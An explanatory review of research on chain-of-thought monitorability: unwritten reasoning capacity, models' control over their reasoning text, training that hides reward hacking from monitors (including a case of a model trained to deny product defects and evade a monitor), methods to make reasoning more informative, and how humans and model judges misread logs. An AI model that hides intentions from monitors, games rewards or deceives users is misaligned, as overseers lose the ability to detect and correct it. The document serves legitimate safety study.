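Researchers usually express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a person, and have the model answer immediately. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

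AISI measured this on problems from mathematics competitions. OpenAI reports AISI's September results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with AISI's warning that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI's wider December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese press account of that report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), puts Astra at about 40 minutes of a strong student's time and every earlier model at no more than about 6. Astra's figure is higher there than in the September results, but the jump is at least sixfold in both.

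*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers much more than mathematics, with 37 benchmarks. In 31 of them, the whole answer is a single token. These are some of the scores without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
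| GPQA-Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups. On similar problems, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching test found that Qwen3-4B's answers depended on most of the steps it wrote. The two sets of problems are not identical, but the comparison suggests that a stronger model can do without some steps that a weaker one needs.

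To turn such results into a time horizon, the researchers fitted a curve that can be written as follows:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

P(t) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection contained too few long problems to show at what length its success rate drops. The fit to the single-token tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit.

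The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that nothing in the data shows Astra would fail every problem longer than two hours, and preferred to conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would surely fail some longer ones. They agreed that the method was not very principled and that the field needs longer tests. The lower end of their range is better supported than the upper end.

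The fitted curve is also shallow. With h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554, the chance of success is 80 per cent at a minute and a half and still 34 per cent at an hour. One reason is that the average combines very different abilities. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen and more than two hours on spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A single average horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether Astra could do a particular step without writing it out.

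The upward trend is clear despite these problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their best guess for Astra, released in September 2026, was between 15 and 40 minutes.

### Better prediction

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, traces much of this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models that came out of pretraining with a lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

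perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

A plausible reason for the link is that a model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. When a text states a result without the working, the model can predict it well only by working out the result without writing out the steps. Developers can't easily avoid this effect, because they want the general gains in capability that come with low perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the correlation and calls on all frontier developers to publish their models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT time horizons.

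### Looped computation and the reports about Astra

OpenAI's November study also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. The one that has attracted the most attention is recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, in which a model runs its activations through some of its layers several times before producing a token. If a model with 100 layers runs 40 of them three times, each token gets 180 layers of processing. The necessity argument still applies, but the model can do more computation before it has to write.

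A more radical design would feed a model's activations back in as its next input without turning them into tokens. Results from the top layer could then return to the bottom layer without appearing in the text, and the necessity argument would no longer hold. Researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese".

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. According to the story, which Mowshowitz quotes, the technique makes less of a model's thinking visible, though not necessarily to a significant degree in Astra.

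OpenAI staff made narrower statements, which Mowshowitz also quotes. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitorability was getting worse, but attributed this to causes that did not depend on architecture. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company uses neuralese. Tomek Korbak, by then also at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trains a recurrent model at that scale "is not today". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

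If GPT-4 is a conventional Transformer, Pachocki's figure rules out a model that loops dozens of times before each token, but it allows a small amount of looping. Korbak's remark seems to deny looping, unless he meant only models that carry hidden results from one token to the next. Mowshowitz treats limited looping as established, but draganover still wrote in December that Astra was "reportedly" a looped Transformer. The statements quoted here establish only that Astra's depth is modest.

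What developers can do depends on the cause. Mowshowitz would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's test from Astra's general ability, and thinks something else must explain the rest. If an architectural choice is responsible, a developer could undo it. If better prediction is responsible, a developer would have to give up some capability to restore the old limit, which is why Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI's explanation is wrong.

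### How far models can control their reasoning text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of CoT controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

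The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They had usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued to do so. Telling models that they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts improved compliance with the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words. OpenAI found this reassuring, because models that can't keep their reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to keep their intentions out of it.

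Six months later, OpenAI found that newer models had much more control over their written reasoning. Because longer reasoning is harder to control, OpenAI compared texts of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied with the instructions in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. The rise appeared in all three sets of problems and all eight kinds of instruction. Mowshowitz notes that the comparison understates the practical change, since Astra also writes shorter reasoning. On AISI's version of the test, Astra complied 93 per cent of the time and Sol 48 per cent. Control still weakens as the reasoning gets longer, and according to the 凤凰网 account of the December report, recent models struggle to maintain it over tens of thousands of words.

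The system card includes two examples that pose very different problems for a reader. In one, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem about decaying particles. Astra wrote lines such as "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY", but its text still contained the formula, the intermediate values and the result of 54.13, so a monitor could follow it with little trouble.

In the other, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and were told to think about anything else. The earlier models wrote down a candidate, William Clark, anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer without writing anything about how it got there. Astra could comply because the question needed only recall. It could not have solved the particle problem this way unless it could also do the calculation without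 writing it down. Controllability therefore harms monitoring most on tasks within a model's no-CoT capability, and Korbak reported in September that controllability and no-CoT capability had risen together across several generations of OpenAI's models.

The reason for the rise is not settled. In the March study, larger open models had somewhat more control, but reinforcement learning reduced it. The score of OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Korbak found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI concluded in November that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase control. Pachocki suggests that modern models reason during conversations and tool use, which blurs the boundary between private reasoning and the text that developers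 supervise. Models may also be getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Either could explain why training a small model on mathematics alone had the opposite effect.

### When every step is easy

Developers usually make the steps of a chain small, and a strong model can do small steps without writing them down. A chain of five steps that would each take a person a minute is a five-minute problem. A model on the rough curve fitted to Astra would solve such problems about two-thirds of the time with no written steps. If the final call in the chain still receives the original question, a reviewer can no longer argue that the model must have used the steps because the task was too hard without them, and would have to change a step to test whether it did.

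Withholding information still works, as when a call receives the years 1996 and 2004 but not the question about the bands. Depth lets a model do more with its input, but it can't supply a fact missing from both the input and the model's training. As models become more capable without a chain of thought, the case for separate contexts therefore depends less on what a call can compute and more on what information the developer gives it.

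Within each call, the record becomes less detailed. When assessing a medical trial's risk of bias, a model might once have had to write out its view of the randomisation, the dropouts and the funding before reaching a verdict. A stronger model can weigh all of these without writing them down and output only "low risk". The developer can require a line on each, but a model with high controllability can produce those lines whether or not its verdict depends on them, so a complete set is only weak evidence that it does.

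These results do not show how often models actually bypass their written steps. No-CoT tests make a model answer immediately, whereas in normal use it may choose to write out its reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues' models seldom followed a hint silently even when they could. Controllability tests measure how well a model obeys an explicit instruction, but the concern is that a model might hide something for its own reasons. OpenAI accepts that its test may over- or underestimate a model's ability to do that. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability. OpenAI calls both the no-CoT and controllability measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

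A reader of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* worried that even four minutes' worth of unwritten planning is enough to consider an escape, and that a model could repeat it any number of times during a long task. In an ordinary Transformer, though, these episodes can't build on one another indefinitely. At the next token, the lower layers can't access a conclusion the top layers reached unless the model writes something that preserves it or takes an action that leaves a trace. A plan that has to develop over many stages therefore needs an external record, though the record may look like something harmless, such as a list of train times.

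## How training makes the written steps more or less informative

Controllability tests measure whether a model can change its reasoning text when told to. Training can change the text without an instruction, because reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write whatever tends to come with a high reward. Developers can therefore make the written steps less informative without meaning to. Several research groups have tried to make them more informative.

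### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses, including their reasoning, more likely. If the score depends only on the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests, training makes any reasoning that tends to precede a passing program more likely. OpenAI argues that reasoning trained this way should be informative, because nothing penalises the model for writing down an incriminating plan and training favours text that helps produce the answer.

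Outcome rewards alone sometimes improve monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* links these improvements to responses becoming less varied and so easier to predict. The more monitorable models also gave more weight to the prompt while writing their answers, and often less to their own reasoning. Reasoning can therefore predict the answer better without influencing it more, so any method for improving the reasoning text has to be checked for both effects.

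A reward or penalty on the reasoning adds a second term to the score. Suppose a program that passes its tests earns one point, and reasoning that mentions cheating loses one:

| Response | Tests | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes an honest attempt and fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

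If training penalizes cheating that the model mentions in its written steps, cheating openly gets the same reward as failing honestly, but cheating without mentioning it still gets the same reward as a real solution. On tasks the model can seldom solve, unmentioned cheating is the easiest way to get that reward. The penalty can therefore change what the model writes without changing what it does.

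*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether such training harms monitoring, and proposes predicting when it will by classifying the reward's two terms as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. The terms in the table conflict because the tests reward cheating while the penalty discourages the reasoning that leads to it. A rule that the reasoning must be in English would probably be orthogonal, since it doesn't make any particular answer harder to reach.

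*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) reports the best-known experiment with conflicting reward terms. The researchers trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had another model monitor its chain of thought. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat, and the monitor lost most of its ability to detect the cheating. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the model behaves somewhat worse as a result.

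### The penalty that reached Gemini's reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a case in which this happened by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had been affecting a model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

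The two results measure different things. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning, while the share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google also found that features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26 per cent more common.

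If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while those with some mention in the reasoning would have fallen by about a tenth, from 888 to about 801. Hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that many of the remaining mentions had become briefer or vaguer.

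Someone who searched the model's logs for suspicious words would have seen what looked like steady improvement while the behaviour got worse. The logs also became less useful for finding individual hacks, since over a third left no trace in them, though a careful monitor could still have found the rest.

The penalty was the likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout a similar training run that Google did after hiding the reasoning. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the case as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

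### Pressure from elsewhere

Training may make the written reasoning less informative even when the grader sees only the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a penalty on outputs can do this. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise this to its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, since the output depends on the text before it, so the training strengthens both. The researchers developed two countermeasures that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

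Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, avoid the penalty. When a monitor detects a hack, their method lets the model learn from that response only in a designated set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting these parameters can also remove hacks that the monitor missed, whereas a penalty tends to encourage those hacks because they still earn reward. So far they have tried the method only on small models with simple monitors.

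### Rewarding text that carries information about the output

Training can reward reasoning for its connection to the output, not only for a monitor's approval. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tested such a reward. In one experiment, a flawed grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the reward also depended on a monitor that read the reasoning. One problem asked how much of a melting snowball was left. Without the extra reward, the model reasoned its way to a half but answered −50, and the monitor, which saw only the reasoning, judged it genuine. With the extra reward, the model reasoned its way to a half and gave that as its answer, although the correct answer was a fifth.

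The quantity behind this reward is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer or other output, it is:

I(A; C | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, C)

H(A | P) is a reader's uncertainty about the output after seeing only the prompt, and H(A | P, C) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader has also seen the chain of thought.

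Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turn this into a separate stage of training that needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. For each prompt, the model writes n responses, and the reward for response i is:

rᵢ = (1/|Aᵢ|) [ln p(Aᵢ | P, Cᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ p(Aᵢ | P, Cₖ))]

The first term in the brackets measures how probable the output is under the model, given the chain it actually wrote. The second uses the output's probability averaged over the n chains. Dividing by |Aᵢ|, the length of the output, stops long outputs from scoring higher.

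Suppose a model writes four chains about The Shins and Paramore, and one of them ends in "Yes". The probability of "Yes" is 0.9 after that chain and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because the choice of chain would not affect it.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the rewards for the most informative quarter of chains, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limit how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given chain. Without this limit, a model could raise its score by giving phrases a private meaning, for example by learning to cheat whenever its reasoning contained the word "carefully".

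### What mutual-information training changed

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning they had shortened by rewarding brevity. On GPQA-Diamond, a judge rated how complete and readable its reasoning was, giving it 3.79 out of 4 before the shortening and 3.48 afterwards. Training with the method recovered 56 per cent of this loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems that were not part of the training, it recovered 24 per cent. Task performance stayed the same or improved.

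The other two models hid their misbehavior. A small Qwen model had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating while evading a monitor. A version of GPT-OSS-120B acting as a customer-service assistant had learned to deny product defects. It learned this from invented documents that described such concealment, and from later ones that described a monitor and the threat of being shut down. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning.

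| | Misbehaved before → after | Share the monitor caught before → after | Missed per 100 responses before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tests | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | about 85 → 17 |
| Denying a product defect | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | about 34 → 2 |

The last column is approximate because it is the product of published averages. The programming model improved mainly because it cheated less, while the customer-service model improved mainly because the monitor caught more of its denials. Both models misbehaved less, although the reward included no term for good behaviour, and the share of programs that really worked rose from 11 to 49 per cent.

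Training without the limit on changing outputs had mixed effects. The customer-service model completely stopped denying defects, probably because the limit keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, which in this case was deceptive. But the programming model wrote far fewer working programs, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20 per cent of its honest programs, compared with 4 per cent with the limit.

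The main results for undegraded models come from a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answering harmful requests. Monitors read part of its reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the monitor, balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50 per cent) rose from 64 to 75 per cent on one set of requests and by about five points on two others. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the three sets and stayed about the same on the third.

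These results establish that the text became a better predictor of the output, but it is less clear that it also became more of a cause. The reward includes a causal test, since it scores each output with the model's other chains in place of the original. Only the text differs between those chains, so a model can score well only if its output depends on what it wrote. But a chain that stated its answer and then made up reasons for it would also score well. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* acknowledges that after-the-fact explanations and excerpts of the output can raise mutual information, although its models did not learn to copy their outputs into their reasoning.

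In the programming experiment, Anwar and colleagues swapped reasoning chains between the original and retrained models and found that the improvement came mostly from the new written reasoning. The original model already tended to write correct code after reasoning of that kind, but had rarely produced such reasoning.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary questions. The researchers looked for passages that, when added to a chain, changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of undegraded GPT-OSS-120B's chains with at least one such passage rose from 42 per cent to between 43 and 46 per cent. On Scruples, a set of ethical judgements, the share for a smaller GPT-OSS model rose from 24 to 32 per cent when the prompt favoured one answer. The margins of error overlap in every comparison. The Scruples chains also became about twice as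 long, and these passages made up a smaller part of them, so a reviewer would have had to read more text for each one.

A developer looking for a particular kind of misbehaviour faces a further difficulty. If Y is the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats, the total divides into two parts:

I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | P, Y)

The information that a model's reasoning reveals about its output has two parts, which are what it reveals about a particular property, such as cheating, and what it reveals about the rest of the output. A model could increase the total by describing how it will name its variables, without revealing anything more about cheating.

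The method also does little about unmentioned influences in the prompt. All the chains in a group respond to the same prompt, so if a user's remark pushes every one of them towards "Yes", none is penalised for leaving out the remark. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this point in *Position*. Because a single sycophantic response may look coherent, they propose training models directly on comparisons between responses to differently worded versions of a request. However, they also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made sycophancy worse.

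Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in CoT controllability after accounting for length. This matters because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training, or whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

### Blocking the path from question to answer

Mutual-information training strengthens the path through the reasoning but leaves the direct path from prompt to answer open. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to close that direct path. It requires a faithful chain to satisfy p(A | P, C) = p(A | C), which means that once the chain C is known, the prompt P makes no further difference to the answer A. This is the same idea as completeness in Jia and colleagues' framework.

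They begin by fine-tuning the model on four sets of examples:

- ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, followed by that answer
- questions with a misleading hint added, followed by the original reasoning and answer
- the original reasoning and answer with the question left out

In the last three sets, the model learns only to produce the answer from the reasoning it is given, not to write misleading reasoning itself.

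Wang and colleagues then change how the model uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token in a Transformer draws on earlier ones. The model can attend to the question as usual while it writes its reasoning. When it writes the answer, the software sets the attention score between every answer token and every question token to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The answer can then draw on the reasoning and the answer options but not directly on the question.

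The researchers tested each half separately. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they found:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answer changed when another question replaced the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 2.8% |
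| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 0.8% |

The training reduced the influence of the question but hardly increased the need for the reasoning. Preference training on edited rubrics likewise did little to make decisions follow the written entries. The mask had a much larger effect, although its design largely explains the result with dots. A model that can see only dots and the answer options has little information to use, so its answer will often change.

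Across three small models and four sets of questions, average accuracy was 74.9 per cent with CASE and 70.3 per cent for the original models. Some of that gain must come from ordinary fine-tuning, since the training answers came from a much stronger model. The table shows the mask's effect more clearly: it lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, with or without the training. These averages may not reveal another drawback, which is that a model that has learned to follow reasoning to a wrong answer, and can't look back at the question, has less chance of recovering from its own mistakes.

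The mask makes the answer depend on the model's activations at the reasoning tokens, which can carry more than the written words. When the model wrote "1996" in its reasoning about The Shins, it had access to the question and anything the user had said. The activations at that token may carry some of this information, such as the answer the user expects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried removing the question and having the model process its reasoning afresh, but accuracy and faithfulness were both lower than with the mask. Separate contexts give a stronger guarantee, because only words pass between them.

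The direct path also stays partly open for true-or-false questions, because Wang and colleagues leave the statement being judged visible; without it, the answer makes no sense. On StrategyQA, replacing the question changed 48 per cent of the Llama model's answers with CASE and 38 per cent without it, so by this measure the method increased the model's reliance on the direct path.

### Changing what the model learns from each answer

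Jia and colleagues change the training instead and leave the finished model free to attend to the whole prompt. They keep the usual reward for correct answers, but alter the step in which the model's parameters adjust to that reward. They tried four versions:

- blocking attention from the answer to the prompt during the adjustment
- leaving the calculation intact but preventing the adjustment from strengthening that path
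- letting only the positions in the reasoning directly shape the adjustment
- disturbing the activations of the prompt, so that relying on them becomes less dependable

In one task, models with a billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right three-quarters of the time. Ordinary training can reward a model for copying the guess and writing steps to support it. In another task, models had to repair faulty programs, but they could earn the reward by using a table of the expected test results while their reasoning described a search for the bug.

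The altered training made models more likely to reveal such shortcuts in their written reasoning, and it improved scores on the researchers' measures of how much the answer depended on that text. Some models also became less likely to follow wrong hints. The behavioural results are more convincing than the improved scores, because the training suppresses the same path from prompt to answer that those measures track.

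These methods are meant to make the text a cause of the answer, but they only train a habit, because the direct path is available again whenever someone uses the model. CASE's training had little effect on the need for reasoning until Wang and colleagues added the mask. That is a reason for caution, although Jia and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which may change the model more deeply. The reward for correct answers still pushes towards accuracy during training. The two methods that block attention paths also need extra memory that grows with the square of the text's length, which is a lot for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

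## Why a complete log can still mislead its reader

Training can make a model's answer depend more on its written steps, but that helps people only if they read the steps correctly. Even when the log is complete and every line in it is genuine, a reader may misjudge which step was important, or accept a wrong answer because the reasoning sounds competent.

### Picking out the steps that mattered

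Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They first measured the influences themselves, using DeepSeek-R1 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. In their definition, an earlier step sᵢ influences a target step sₜ if:

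M(q, s₁…sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁…sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ)

M is the sentence the model writes next, q is the question, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers switched off random variation, so only the deletion could cause a difference.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 four-option questions. Each question showed an easy mathematics problem from GSM8K and the reasoning up to a target sentence. Participants had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that changed the target when deleted, and they were shown how the changed sentence would begin. They averaged 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. A technical education, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On half of the questions, a majority chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40 per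 cent of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, seems a more obvious influence, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the question.

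In this example, the deletion changed how the model organised its next sentence, but nothing suggests that it changed the total. Someone asking where the 60 came from would have been right to point to the restated problem. The low scores therefore show that people are bad at predicting how a deletion will change the next sentence. They are weaker evidence that people misjudge which steps led to the answer, although Tutek and colleagues found that people were poor at that too. Accuracy also differed between models. It was 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent, below chance, for Qwen3. With only about 25 questions per model, a few odd ones could explain part of that gap.

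### The formats readers like and the formats that help them

Finding a mistake is a more practical task than tracing an influence, and people can do it well in short texts. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. For the error task, they planted one mistake in some of the texts and left the others correct. The texts averaged about four steps, and participants could also answer "no error" or "cannot determine", so a random choice would be right about one time in six. These are the results for four of the formats:

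| Format | Favourite overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Participants most often named the subproblem format as the best for critical evaluation and for locating errors, but it was one of the worst for locating them and produced the most false alarms. The high transparency ratings for AI Chains were also impressions, so they can't establish that users would have caught more mistakes.

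Lim and colleagues' percentages are rough. Each person judged one text per format in this task, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and three people could account for most of the difference in false alarms. The planted errors also varied between formats, and some may have been easier to spot. A separate task suggests a possible cause. More participants noticed a change of approach in the plan and template formats than in the plain one, but participants agreed little about which step led most directly to the answer (0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Headings seem to help readers see how a text is organised, but not what matters in it.

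### Explanations and wrong answers

Researchers worried about persuasive explanations before reasoning models existed. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found the same for explanations by language models. In that study, people relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or inconsistencies in the explanation.

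In an experiment with reasoning text, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers by DeepSeek-R1 were right, four of which were, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people, so each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

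| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Showing people the model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, too small a difference to rule out chance. More worryingly, people who could read all of the model's reasoning still accepted more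 than half of its wrong answers.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, at 83 per cent, although a different model had written it afterwards and it had no connection with how the answer was produced. The actual reasoning text scored lowest, at 56.5 per cent. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. Feeling that they understood the model was therefore a poor guide to whether it was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) makes the related methodological point that the trust people report can differ from how much they rely on a system.

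### Models as reviewers

Developers increasingly have another model read the log. Taylor and colleagues say that language models commonly review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three models from 2025 do a basic part of this job. They started with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They then used a model to replace one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible version that did not follow from the steps before it.

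In the first task, the judge received one step and everything before it, and had to decide whether the step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Flagged a faulty step | Flagged a sound step | Flagged a faulty solution | Flagged a sound solution |
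|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges did fairly well on single steps and much worse on whole solutions. The best judge, o4-mini, identified the exact faulty step in 68 per cent of flawed solutions. That is far above chance, since the typical solution had 13 steps, but false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain a faulty step. At these rates, o4-mini would flag 94 of the flawed solutions and 364 of the 900 sound ones. Only 68 of these 458 warnings would identify the actual mistake.

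The judges had even more trouble with missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10 and 70 per cent of the middle steps and had the judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70 per cent deleted, the average rating stayed around 3. Some generosity is reasonable, because a capable reader can fill in an easy step. But the judges' rankings also followed the reference ratings, which themselves came from GPT-4.1, only weakly, so a high rating is weak evidence that no steps are missing.

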